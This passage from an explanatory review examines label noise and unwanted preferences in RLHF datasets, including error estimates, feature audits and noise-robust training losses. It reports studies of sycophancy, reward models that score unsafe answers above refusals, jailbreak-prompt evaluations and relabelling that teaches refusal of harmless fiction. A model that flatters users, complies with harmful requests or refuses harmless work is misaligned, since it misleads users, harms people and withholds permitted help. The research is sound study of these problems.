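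SHP's 47.77% is close to what this kind of guessing would produce. Its sample count of 355,456 doesn't show whether that is the cause, because it matches neither the 385,563 pairs in the full dataset nor twice that number. The method suits HelpSteer much better, because HelpSteer's annotators scored one answer at a time.

*Confident Learning* also assumes that the chance of an error depends only on an item's true class. Pan and colleagues argue that this is unrealistic for preference data, where complicated or ambiguous prompts cause more mistakes. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes how inaccurate predictions make confident learning miss real errors or misclassify them, and treats the method's output as an estimate that humans then validate. Pan and colleagues report no human check of the answers flagged in HH-RLHF or SHP.

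The estimate matters for Pan and colleagues' own method, SelectiveRM, which compares each label with the reward model's predictions for similar texts and leaves out the examples that fit worst. They set the share to leave out equal to Cleanlab's noise rate. For HH-RLHF, this would mean discarding about 39% of the samples, including many good labels if the estimate is too high. They didn't try this. Their main experiments used the three datasets with low estimates and added errors by flipping labels at known rates, so their results show how SelectiveRM handles artificial mistakes.

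### Why annotators disagree

Datasets with several labels per pair make it easier to separate mistakes from differences in taste. For *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual judgements behind two such datasets, which had previously been public only in combined form. MultiPref has four annotators per pair and HelpSteer2 has three to five. Both used recruited annotators rather than volunteers.

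Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different answers, unless everyone had at most a slight preference. 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. Annotators *strongly* preferred opposite answers in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

The researchers then read samples of diverging pairs and recorded the causes. A pair could have several, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

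| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Two different styles of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute over 75% of disagreements between annotators to causes such as length, complexity or an unclear request. For example, someone asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer is 356 words long and the other is 53, and annotators disagree about which is better, though neither side has misread anything.

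Errors in the answers are still a common cause of disagreement, especially in HelpSteer2. Some annotators miss a false statement, while others notice it but don't think it matters much. Missing one is a mistake by most standards, so not all disagreement is harmless. Classifying the causes is also partly a matter of judgement. Three of the researchers independently labelled the same pairs with causes and agreed only moderately, with a kappa just below 0.6.

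Ordinary reward models handle these disagreements badly. When Zhang and colleagues trained one on MultiPref's majority labels, it gave the chosen answer an average 79% chance of winning on pairs where annotators agreed. It still gave one answer a 66% chance when most annotators had called the pair a tie, and its predictions for diverging pairs were similar to those for agreed pairs.

### Votes from unpaid visitors

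All the estimates for HH-RLHF concern paid crowdworkers. The closest evidence on unpaid contributors comes from Chatbot Arena and similar sites, where researchers asked experts to judge some of the pairs that visitors had judged.

| Site | Agreement between users and experts | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 72% to 83% | 79.4% and 89.8% |
| VisionArena, without ties | 72% | 77% |
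| VisionArena, with ties | 56% | 59% |
| BigCodeArena | 80.4% and 86.0% | 83.2% |

Chiang and colleagues sampled 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13B and 160 between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. They found that users agreed with experts 5 to 10 percentage points less often than experts agreed with each other. They attributed most of this gap to users making mistakes or overlooking factual errors, and most of the disagreement between experts to prompts with no single right answer.

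*VisionArena* (2024), which covers conversations about images, reports a gap of only 3 to 5 points on 100 battles. *BigCodeArena* (2025) had two experienced programmers run the code from 470 sessions before choosing. One of them agreed with the original voters more often than with the other programmer.

Comparing users with experts and experts with one another is more informative than a single agreement rate like Anthropic's 63%, because the agreement between experts gives some idea of how much to expect from careful people. By that standard, users of these sites did quite well, although experts can share blind spots and two of the three samples are small.

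Applying the Arena figures to OpenAssistant is a guess, because its volunteers had a different task, ranking human-written answers under detailed guidelines. The release omits their individual votes, so estimating the noise rate would require new judgements on a sample of the answers.

### What "wrong" means under each method

| Method | Result for HH-RLHF | What counts against a label |
|---|---|---|
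| Anthropic researchers label the same pairs | About 37% disagreement | A researcher chose the other answer |
| Eight outside reward models | About 26% of pairs | Fewer than half scored the chosen answer higher |
| Three annotators read a sample | 25% of a sample rich in doubtful pairs | Most preferred the rejected answer |
| Ten reward models trained on HH-RLHF | About 25% of pairs | The rejected answer had the higher average score |
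| Cleanlab | 38.97% of samples, probably single answers | A classifier's prediction conflicted with the label |

Nobody has shown that the two model-based results near 25% pick out the same pairs, so they may not confirm each other. Both methods also count a label as an error when it reflects a worker's unusual taste.

Yeh and colleagues' reading allows a rough count of plain mistakes alone. No model agreed with the label in 7.11% of pairs, and mislabelling explained 64% of the cases in that group where annotators also opposed the label. Plain mistakes in this group therefore make up at most about 4.5% of the dataset. If they were equally common among pairs where one to three models agreed, plain mistakes in the two groups together would make up about 16% of the dataset. The true share is probably lower, because annotators opposed the label less often as more models agreed with it. The calculation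 rests on a few dozen pairs and leaves out any mistakes that most of the models shared.

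## Which behaviours the recorded preferences reward

A label can record a person's choice correctly and still reward behaviour that a developer doesn't want. For example, if a Chatbot Arena visitor asks for something cruel and votes for an answer that complies over one that refuses, the vote is accurate by the site's own standard but rewards compliance with the request.

Wrong labels and unwanted preferences need different remedies. Having more people judge each pair tends to cancel out careless mistakes, but it doesn't remove a preference that most of them share. Error-finding software doesn't help much either, because most of the labels fit a widespread preference. The software might even flag the few votes for a refusal as mistakes. To find unwanted preferences, researchers have to work out what the chosen answers have in common.

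### Letting the data propose the features

The simplest approach is to pick a trait, such as length, and check whether people favour it, but this only finds preferences someone thought to look for. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses software to propose the traits instead.

The first step is to turn each of the two answers into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text, with similar texts getting similar lists. Subtracting one answer's embedding from the other's gives 1,536 numbers that describe how the answers differ, but a reader can't interpret any of these numbers individually.

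A sparse autoencoder makes these numbers easier to interpret. It is a small neural network that compresses its input into a set of features and then tries to rebuild the input from them. Movva and colleagues allow 32 features per dataset, of which only about four can be active for a typical pair. With so few features, the network rebuilds its input best when each one captures a difference that recurs across many pairs, such as one answer using emojis. The feature's sign shows which answer has more of that trait.

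The network never receives the human choices, so at this stage the features show only which preferences a dataset *could* measure. For example, if both answers to every prompt were equally formal, the choices could not show whether people prefer formal answers.

To name a feature, Movva and colleagues show GPT-5 five pairs with high values for that feature and ask what distinguishes the answers. They repeat this with different pairs to get five candidate names. A smaller model then applies each name to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the best name only if the model's judgements correlate significantly with the feature's values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features per dataset passed.

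The human choices come in at the last step, a logistic regression for each feature:

P(A over B) = σ(α + β·z + γ·ℓ)

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley–Terry model, z is the feature's value and ℓ is the difference in word count. The coefficient β shows how well the feature predicts the choice after allowing for length, since people often favour longer answers. Movva and colleagues convert β into a change in win rate by comparing pairs where answer A has more of the feature with pairs where answer B does.

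As a check, they compared predictions from the features with those of a reward model fine-tuned on the same data. On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. They achieved 93% for Chatbot Arena but only 30% for HH-RLHF, so the named features leave out much of what drove the choices of Anthropic's crowdworkers. The method also uses the answers without the prompt, so it is poor at detecting whether an answer is correct or agrees with the user.

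### What seven datasets reward

Movva and colleagues removed non-English conversations and questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding. The table lists some of the strongest or most revealing effects in the remaining data, as percentage-point changes in win rate.

| Dataset | Who chose | Rewarded | Penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Site visitors | Headings, lists and bold text (+19) | Refusing the request (−31) |
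| HH-RLHF | Paid crowdworkers | Direct advice instead of clarifying questions (+7) | Going along with violent or illegal requests (−14) |
| Reddit (a later version of SHP) | Reddit voters | Concise, direct advice (+31) | Brief replies with no substance (−12) |
| PRISM | Recruited annotators | Informative answers instead of refusals or brief acknowledgements (+44) | Declining to give opinions on controversial topics (−14) |
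| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | Concrete, practical suggestions (+36) | Prose instead of lists (−48) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | Reflective, essay-style answers (+10) | Fulfilling a harmful request (−34) |
| Tulu 3 mixture | Varies by source | Coherent, fluent language (+43) | A bare yes, no or label (−21) |

Reddit voters also slightly favoured jokes. Answering with a joke or one-liner instead of detailed guidance raised a comment's win rate by 3 points, compared with 7 for informal language or slang and 10 for anecdotes and encouragement in place of practical guidance. The anecdotes are probably a bigger concern than the jokes for anyone training an assistant on Reddit votes.

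Movva and colleagues compared five datasets by having a language model mark the same features in 10,000 pairs from each. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but less likely in HH-RLHF. Developers often mix preference datasets, and a mixture of these would reward jokes in some records and penalise them in others.

Some preferences are reasonable in the conversations where people expressed them but could still mislead a model trained on them. In Community Alignment, answers that stressed environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. The examples suggest that the advice was off-topic. In one, the user wants stylish outfits for a formal event, and the rejected answer recommends renting or buying second-hand to be eco-friendly. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since three-quarters of the annotators described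 themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on such pairs might also penalise sustainability advice when a user asks for it.

HH-RLHF carries a similar risk, because a model trained on it could learn to sound certain when it isn't. Its crowdworkers' preferences show a 14-point penalty for answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question, though the workers may only have wanted a useful answer.

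The preferences in Chatbot Arena are harder to explain as a misunderstanding. Three of the five features with the largest effects were potentially unsafe, and the strongest was a dislike of refusals. Movva and colleagues found that in the pairs where this feature was most active, one answer typically refused a toxic request and the other often supplied unsafe content, which visitors overwhelmingly chose. Visitors also voted against answers that avoided sexual descriptions, by 14 points, and this effect persisted after the researchers controlled for refusals. Ivison and colleagues had already found Arena data weak on safety when they compared 14 preference datasets.

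### Flipping 1,000 Arena votes

Movva and colleagues then tested whether changing these votes would make a model safer. They ranked the Arena pairs by the strength of the refusal feature and swapped the chosen and rejected labels in up to 1,000 of the highest-ranked pairs, making the refusal the preferred answer. This changed only a small share of the data, since the two Arena releases they used contain about 100,000 and 140,000 records before filtering.

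A three-billion-parameter reward model was fine-tuned separately on the original votes and the altered ones, and both versions were tested on RewardBench 2. Random scoring would pick the right answer 25% of the time in the benchmark's safety section.

| Training data | Accuracy on safety |
|---|---|
| Original Arena votes | 8.9% |
| Arena votes with 1,000 pairs flipped | 46.2% |

The "+37%" in the paper's abstract is the difference between these two figures in percentage points. Accuracy rose about fivefold. On the benchmark's non-safety parts, including mathematics and following instructions, accuracy stayed within the 95% confidence interval of the original model's score. Movva and colleagues describe this as no loss of general performance, though a small loss could fit inside that interval.

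The starting figure of 8.9% is far below chance, whereas random label errors would have pulled the reward model towards 25%. The model had learned from the votes to score unsafe answers consistently higher.

This is strong evidence that flipping a few well-chosen votes can reverse a bad tendency in a reward model, but weaker evidence about assistants. Movva and colleagues didn't train an assistant on the altered votes, and the improved reward model still got more than half of the safety items wrong. They also didn't try deleting the votes instead of flipping them. Deletion would have removed the reward for unsafe answers without inventing a preference for refusing.

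Some of the flips are debatable. In one flagged pair, a user asks for a mock interview with a plane-crash survivor who has clearly eaten the other passengers. The chosen answer writes it as black comedy, while the rejected one objects to "implied harmful acts". Many readers would agree with the user's choice. Far fewer would defend another chosen answer, which describes a woman's sexual temptation by her dog. The feature marks both pairs as unsafe content preferred over a refusal, so flipping by feature value alone also teaches a model to refuse some harmless fiction.

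### Measuring traits chosen in advance

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, mainly work from a prepared list of traits, such as "is more concise" or "makes more confident statements". A language model reads each pair and marks which answer shows the trait more, or that both or neither do. The researchers then compare these marks with the human choices:

strength = κ × relevance

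Relevance is the share of pairs in which one answer shows the trait more than the other. κ (kappa) measures how well the human choices agree with the trait, corrected for chance. For example, if two answers differ in politeness in half of all pairs, and people choose the politer one in 60% of those, κ is 0.2 and the strength is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Negative values mean that people tend to choose the answer that shows the trait less.

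In 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena, the most rewarded traits were structured formatting (0.17), verbosity (0.16) and factual correctness as judged by a language model (0.11), followed by giving more examples and sounding more confident (0.10 each). Concision scored lowest, at −0.09, and admitting limitations or uncertainty scored −0.05.

Refusing also scored only −0.05, which looks small beside Movva and colleagues' 31 points. The results are compatible because strength depends partly on how often a trait comes up, and in most pairs neither answer refuses. Strength is a good guide to what a dataset rewards overall, but someone who reads only the top of the list could miss a rare preference with serious consequences.

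Findeis and colleagues also analysed MultiPref, where two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo judged every pair. All of them favoured longer answers, to different degrees.

| Trait | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30 and 0.32 | 0.37 and 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22 and 0.23 | 0.25 and 0.26 | 0.29 |

Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts and language models may rely on simpler rules of thumb than experts do. If so, replacing crowdworkers' labels with an LLM judge's could remove some mistakes but strengthen the preference for longer responses. The experts' scores suggest that using knowledgeable annotators would weaken that preference without eliminating it.

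PRISM concentrates on controversial subjects. Its annotators, like Chatbot Arena users, preferred verbose, confident and apparently correct responses. Unlike those users, they also preferred more polite and less casual language.

Neither audit can establish why people chose as they did. Findeis and colleagues point out that "encouraged" means only that a trait correlates with the choices. For example, annotators may have chosen longer answers because they wanted more information, but a model trained on those choices can still learn to be long-winded.

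### Flattery

Sycophancy is when a model tells users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth. Auditing for it requires reading the prompt, because whether an answer agrees with the user depends on what the user said.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested how well 23 features of an answer predict crowdworkers' choices in the helpfulness data from HH-RLHF. The features included truthfulness, empathy and whether the answer matched the user's beliefs, and GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of answers on them. The resulting predictions were right for 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as accurate as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

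Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of whether a response was chosen, though not always the best. No single feature shifted the probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. The crowdworkers also rewarded truthfulness. The analysis couldn't separate flattery from warranted agreement, because a good answer will usually match the user's beliefs when those beliefs are true.

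In a separate experiment, Sharma and colleagues asked crowdworkers to choose between a convincing answer that endorsed a misconception and one that corrected it with an explanation. The workers, who couldn't look anything up, usually preferred the correction, but less often for the harder misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2, trained partly on HH-RLHF, scored the endorsing answer higher almost half the time on the hardest ones.

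Three years later, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) separated the two kinds of agreement in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer endorsed it. They then took the share of pairs in which the chosen answer was more agreeable and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable. The differences below are in percentage points.

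| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

People had only a weak overall preference for agreement, and in HH-RLHF it was much stronger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones. This makes Sharma and colleagues' result look less alarming, because they were probably measuring, in part, approval of answers that correctly agreed with the user. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where visitors favoured agreement most when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, such as a bad justification for treating someone poorly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking each kind of claim separately and reweighting the data where correction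 is needed.

Cleaning preference labels may do little to reduce sycophancy if models learn it before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. After instruction tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

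Yang and colleagues also found that chosen answers activated an internal "sycophancy direction" in the models more than rejected ones did, so the preference data still encouraged sycophancy. But the instruction data was about as sycophantic by this measure, and there was far more of it. The models were small, and other language models had written much of their instruction data, possibly after learning to flatter from their own preference training. Even so, the result is a good reason to check instruction datasets for flattering answers.

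### Who decides that a preference is unwanted

Movva and colleagues describe the Arena votes against refusals as misaligned, but the visitors followed the site's instructions. Calling their votes unwanted requires a standard from outside the data. In the relabelling experiment, the researchers chose the feature and the makers of RewardBench 2 defined safety, both without asking the visitors.

A fair objection to flipping votes is that people value crowdsourced data partly because it records what users want, not what developers think they should want. A developer who flips every inconvenient vote ends up with a dataset of their own opinions that still looks like public feedback. Commercial interests are also at stake. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the Arena leaderboard with 1,000 votes flipped, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 16 of 30 models moved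 by at least 50 points.

Leaving the data unchanged is also a choice. A developer who trains on raw Arena votes is choosing to let the tastes of one website's visitors determine when a model refuses, even when an answer could hurt someone who never voted. Training on HH-RLHF instead would have rewarded refusing violent and illegal requests, because Anthropic asked its red-teamers which answer was more harmful rather than which they liked. If a developer mixes the two datasets without adjustment, their relative sizes partly determine when the model refuses. Yang and colleagues add that blaming flattery on users' preferences draws attention away from the developers who select the training data.

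The reply shows convincingly that developers can't avoid responsibility, but not that any particular edit is right. The case for overriding votes is strongest when the preferred answer could harm other people, and weakest for matters of taste. In Community Alignment, for instance, annotators strongly preferred lists to prose overall, yet Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them preferred prose. Nobody needs to correct either group, and a model could learn each user's preference from a few choices.

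Anyone who changes votes should publish the rule they used and keep the original votes beside the new ones. Later researchers could then restore the original vote on the interview with the plane-crash survivor without undoing the other changes.

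## What label noise does to training, in theory

Reward models trained on HH-RLHF learn to recognise better answers even though a quarter or more of its labels may be wrong. A simple theory of random mistakes explains why, and shows how much extra data is needed to make up for them. The theory is less reliable when mistakes cluster on particular kinds of answer pairs, and it gives misleading results when people disagree because they want different things.

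### Random flips

In the Bradley–Terry model, a person chooses answer A over answer B with probability s(d), where d is A's score minus B's and s is the logistic function. Now suppose that something swaps the recorded label with probability e, whatever the pair contains. The record shows A as the winner if the person chose A and the label stayed put, or if the person chose B and the label flipped:

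observed chance = (1 − e) · s(d) + e · (1 − s(d)) = e + (1 − 2e) · s(d)

While e is below one half, 1 − 2e is positive, so a larger gap between two answers still gives the better one a higher observed chance of winning, and equal answers still each win 50% of the time. The better answer therefore wins most of the recorded comparisons, and enough data will reveal the right order. At one half the labels are random, and above one half the order reverses.

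Flipped labels make score differences look smaller. At a noise rate of 25%, a one-point gap produces a 62% win rate instead of 73%, so an ordinary fit estimates the gap at about 0.47. It estimates a four-point gap at 1.05. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that a reward model needs only the right order to pick the best of several answers, so shrinkage does no harm in that use. It matters more in RLHF, which weighs the score against a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Halving every score has the same effect as doubling that penalty.

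The main cost is in data. Fisher information measures how much one label reveals about d:

information per pair = (slope of the observed chance)² / (chance × (1 − chance))

For nearly equal answers, the chance is about one half with or without flips, so the denominator doesn't change. Flips multiply the slope by 1 − 2e, so they multiply the information by (1 − 2e)². A noisy pair carries 64% as much information as a clean one when e is 10%, 25% when e is 25%, and 4% when e is 40%. The loss is greater for lopsided pairs, because flips add randomness to labels that would otherwise be predictable.

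Proofs about actual training methods contain the same factor. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, show for a simplified class of models that their noise-corrected DPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many pairs as ordinary DPO needs with clean labels. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, study ordinary DPO and two related methods. They find that, given enough data and internal representations that separate the two kinds of example well, errors on new pairs stay near zero until the noise rate nears one half. With poor separation, the number of examples needed rises steeply.

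Im and Li checked this by flipping labels in test questions about how an AI would behave. Accuracy fell sooner for questions about wanting to remove safety precautions than for questions about a behaviour the models represented more distinctly. An instruction-tuned Llama model with eight billion parameters withstood the noise best and a three-billion-parameter one worst. The damage from a given noise rate therefore depends on the model as well as the dataset.

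### Turning agreement into error

Anthropic's researchers agreed with crowdworkers on about 63% of pairs. If two raters make mistakes independently at the same rate e, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

At 63% agreement, e is about 24.5% if both raters err equally often. If the researchers never made mistakes, every disagreement would be a crowdworker's error, so the crowdworkers' error rate would be 37%. The assumption matters because a near-equal pair keeps 26% of its information at the lower rate but only 7% at the higher one.

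Researchers don't always state which assumption they are making. In *Robust Preference Optimization with Provable Noise Tolerance for LLMs*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured agreement of 57% to 76% among people and language models comparing summaries of Reddit posts. From this they estimated that roughly 25% to 45% of labels were noise. That is close to one minus the agreement rate, so they were in effect assuming that one rater is always right. If both raters made errors independently and at the same rate, the estimate would be about 14% to 31%.

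Both calculations can be wrong. If two raters believe the same fluent but false answer, they agree, and the formula underestimates the error rate. Close calls make the formula overestimate it, because raters can disagree without any labels being flipped. Two raters who choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts would agree 63% of the time if every pair had a gap of about 1.1 points.

### Removing or flipping doubtful pairs

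Suppose 2,500 of a dataset's 10,000 pairs have the wrong label, and a detector flags 3,000 pairs as doubtful. Random flagging would catch 750 errors. A fairly good detector might catch 1,800 and a weaker one 1,200.

With 1,800 correct flags, 700 errors remain unflagged. Removing every flagged pair leaves 7,000 pairs, including those 700 errors. Flipping every flagged pair corrects 1,800 labels but makes 1,200 correct labels wrong, so the dataset has 1,900 errors, including the 700 unflagged ones. The last column of the table gives the equivalent number of clean pairs, calculated by multiplying the number of pairs, n, by the information each one keeps.

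| Treatment | Pairs | Wrong labels | Noise rate | n(1 − 2e)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 2,500 | 25% | 2,500 |
| 1,800 correct flags, flip | 10,000 | 1,900 | 19% | 3,844 |
| 1,800 correct flags, remove | 7,000 | 700 | 10% | 4,480 |
| 1,200 correct flags, flip | 10,000 | 3,100 | 31% | 1,444 |
| 1,200 correct flags, remove | 7,000 | 1,300 | 18.6% | 2,766 |

With the weaker detector, flipping is worse than doing nothing, while removal still helps slightly. In this example, removal beats leaving the data alone once about 36% of the flags are correct. Flipping reduces the noise rate only if more than half are correct, and it beats removal only if about 70% are.

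Evidence from other kinds of data fits this pattern. In text-classification datasets, *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) found that flipping worked better than filtering for labels that contradicted language models' confident predictions, but worse for labels chosen at random. *Improving Label Error Detection and Elimination with Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) warns that an imprecise detector can discard so many correctly labelled images that too few remain for training. Experiments on preference data have generally favoured removal.

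The calculation assumes that the remaining errors are random, that all pairs are equally useful and that every pair has a right answer. Real detectors tend to flag difficult pairs, so removing the flagged pairs can leave a dataset of easy questions. Flipping their labels keeps the difficult questions but can't repair a pair with two bad answers. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) notes that relabelling can introduce new errors, but its tests assume that every mislabelled item found gets the correct label.

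The table also assumes that training gives every remaining pair equal weight. After flipping with the better detector, the 7,000 unflipped pairs have a noise rate of 10% and the 3,000 flipped pairs have a rate of 40%. If training weighted the two groups by their reliability, they would be worth 4,480 and 120 clean pairs, or 4,600 in total. That is slightly more than removal achieves, so the flipped labels contain some information, but only a method that accounts for their noise can use it.

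### Losses that allow for noise

A loss is the number that training tries to make small. Let L be the ordinary DPO loss for a recorded label and L′ the loss if chosen and rejected were swapped. An earlier method called conservative DPO mixes the two, so that the model never becomes too sure of any label. Chowdhury and colleagues instead subtract the second from the first:

conservative loss = (1 − e) · L + e · L′

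corrected loss = ((1 − e) · L − e · L′) / (1 − 2e)

Suppose e is 25%, which makes the corrected loss 1.5L − 0.5L′, and the model gives the truly better answer a 73% chance of winning. If the label is right, the ordinary loss is 0.31 and the corrected loss is −0.19. If the label is wrong, they are 1.31 and 1.81. Since the label is right three times out of four, the corrected loss averages 0.75 × (−0.19) + 0.25 × 1.81 = 0.31, the same loss a clean label would give. The conservative loss doesn't average to the clean-label loss in this way.

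The correction makes every label, right or wrong, affect training more strongly. It doesn't identify the wrong labels and relies on the right ones being in the majority. Individual updates therefore become more erratic as e approaches one half, and training needs more pairs to average them out.

The developer must also supply e. Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their proofs that e is known and suggest tuning it in practice. The published estimates of e for HH-RLHF lead to very different corrections. At 25% the multipliers are 1.5 and −0.5, but at Cleanlab's 38.97% they are about 2.8 and −1.8.

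The method works very well when the noise is truly random and its rate is known. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews from 10,000 preference pairs after flipping each label with 40% probability. A sentiment classifier gave the resulting reviews an average score of 0.99, the same as with clean labels. Ordinary DPO scored 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83.

Liang and colleagues propose a loss that doesn't require knowing the noise rate. Ordinary DPO gives the most weight to labels that the model disagrees with most, which helps when the model is wrong but increases the damage when the label is wrong. Their loss gives these labels less weight. But a correct label can also contradict the model, especially when it records something the model hasn't learned yet, so they mix their loss with ordinary DPO.

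### Errors that depend on the pair

Annotators make mistakes more often on some pairs than on others. Sun and colleagues assume that annotators become more accurate as the gap in quality between the two answers widens. In one of their worked cases, a single model writes both answers and their quality follows a bell curve. The annotators label 67.5% of pairs correctly, but if the variance in quality is ten times larger, the same annotators get 84.3% right. The noise rate therefore depends partly on the answers being compared, so the rate for Anthropic's crowdworkers would not transfer directly to OpenAssistant's volunteers, even if both groups were equally careful.

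Labeling mistakes do little harm when the two answers are nearly equal in quality. They are serious when the answers differ greatly but the difference is hard to see, as with the fluent, inaccurate explanation of US elections. If 80% of a dataset's pairs have a noise rate of 15% and the other 20%, all involving subtle falsehoods, have a rate of 65%, the overall rate is a seemingly manageable 25%. But most labels on the subtle falsehoods are wrong, so collecting more such labels makes the model more confident in the wrong order. Correcting the loss for a uniform 25% noise rate makes this worse, because the correction amplifies whichever order most labels in each group support.

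Im and Li expect their results to hold when the error rate varies across pairs, if the average rate replaces e. That is plausible when the error-prone pairs resemble the rest, but not when the errors are concentrated on one kind of answer.

In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) estimate a separate probability that each pair's label is flipped, based on the length of the answers, the predictability of the text under the model and the gap between the model's scores for the two answers. A pair with an estimated probability of 50% has no effect on training, and above 50% training favours the rejected answer. In their test on UltraFeedback, they flipped 40% of the labels based on features of the pairs instead of at random. With Chowdhury and colleagues' uniform correction, the model then picked the better answer 47.7% of the time, which is worse than guessing, compared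 with 70.8% with the new method.

The test suited their method, since they generated the flips from the kind of features it looks for. With no added flips, the method was a few points more accurate than the uniform correction, but its answers were no better than ordinary DPO's. The estimates are also somewhat circular, because the proof that they converge assumes a model that already predicts people's true preferences.

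*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) adds a third possibility, a tie, and treats each pair as a mixture of correct, flipped and tied, so the model avoids learning a strong preference between two equally good or equally bad answers. Against ordinary DPO, it won 52% to 59% of comparisons on UltraFeedback prompts, depending on the model, but 46% to 65% on HH-RLHF prompts. It also uses the scores of the model being trained to assess labels, so it could treat the model's own bias as a labelling error.

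A 50–50 vote can mean that two answers are equally good, or that one is much better in a way few people noticed. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models this by multiplying the true gap in quality by the attention people pay to it, and shows that when attention is low, the information per label falls with the square of attention. Many combinations of quality, attention and habitual preference predict the same votes, so even unlimited votes alone can't show which combination is right.

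Uneven attention can also reverse a ranking when most people choose the better option in every pair. In Xing's example, A is better than B and B is better than C. People might prefer A to B 60% of the time and A to C 60% of the time, but B to C 88% of the time because C's faults are obvious. B's average win rate would then be 64% and A's 60%, and a Bradley–Terry fit would rank B first.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, with unlimited data and every pair equally likely to be compared, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by their average win rate. Random flips pull all these averages towards 50% in the same proportion, so the ranking stays the same, but errors that depend on the pair can change it.

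Xing found signs of this problem in Chatbot Arena, where the strengths of preference between models don't add up as they would on a single scale. Uneven attention could explain this, but so could differences in visitors' tastes. Random flips could also produce the pattern, because they shrink large gaps proportionally more than small ones.

### When disagreement is not error

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the person is or which instructions they followed. They imagine a chatbot that helps US students apply to college. Low-income students need to hear about the Pell Grant, a form of financial aid, but most users have higher incomes and prefer other advice.

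Suppose that 80% of users vote against the grant information and 20% vote for it, and that all of them correctly report what they want. Two users picked at random will agree 68% of the time. The formula for equal, independent errors converts this to a 20% error rate, although nobody has made a mistake. An error detector trained on the votes would probably flag the low-income students' votes, and flipping those labels would erase the need they reported.

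Even without cleaning, a single reward model handles the two groups in a way that a developer might not choose. It ranks responses by average win rate, which is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points according to its place in each voter's ranking. This rule takes little account of how much the choice matters to each voter. If including the grant information benefits a low-income student by 10 units and annoys everyone else by 1 unit, the average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units, yet the reward model learns to leave the information out.

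Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count and average benefit rank answers in the same order when differences between people act like identical random noise on every answer. Otherwise the two orders can differ, and no algorithm can always recover the order of average benefit from comparisons alone. The Borda count gives little weight to strong feelings, which is sometimes an advantage because it stops a small group with extreme views from dominating. But it can also reward people for misreporting their preferences, for example by ranking a favourite's main rival last.

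HH-RLHF has a hidden context because some workers judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together. They measured how often each model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to get around a chatbot's safeguards.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
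|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, ordinary training | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, range of scores, cautious choice | 13.4% | 66.2% |

For the last row, they trained a model to give each answer a range of possible scores and judged answers by the low end of the range. An answer that is helpful but dangerous has a wide range, so it scores badly. This roughly halved the preference for harmful answers and lowered accuracy by two points. The improvement came from using the low end, since judging by the average of the range gave a worse result than ordinary training (32.1%).

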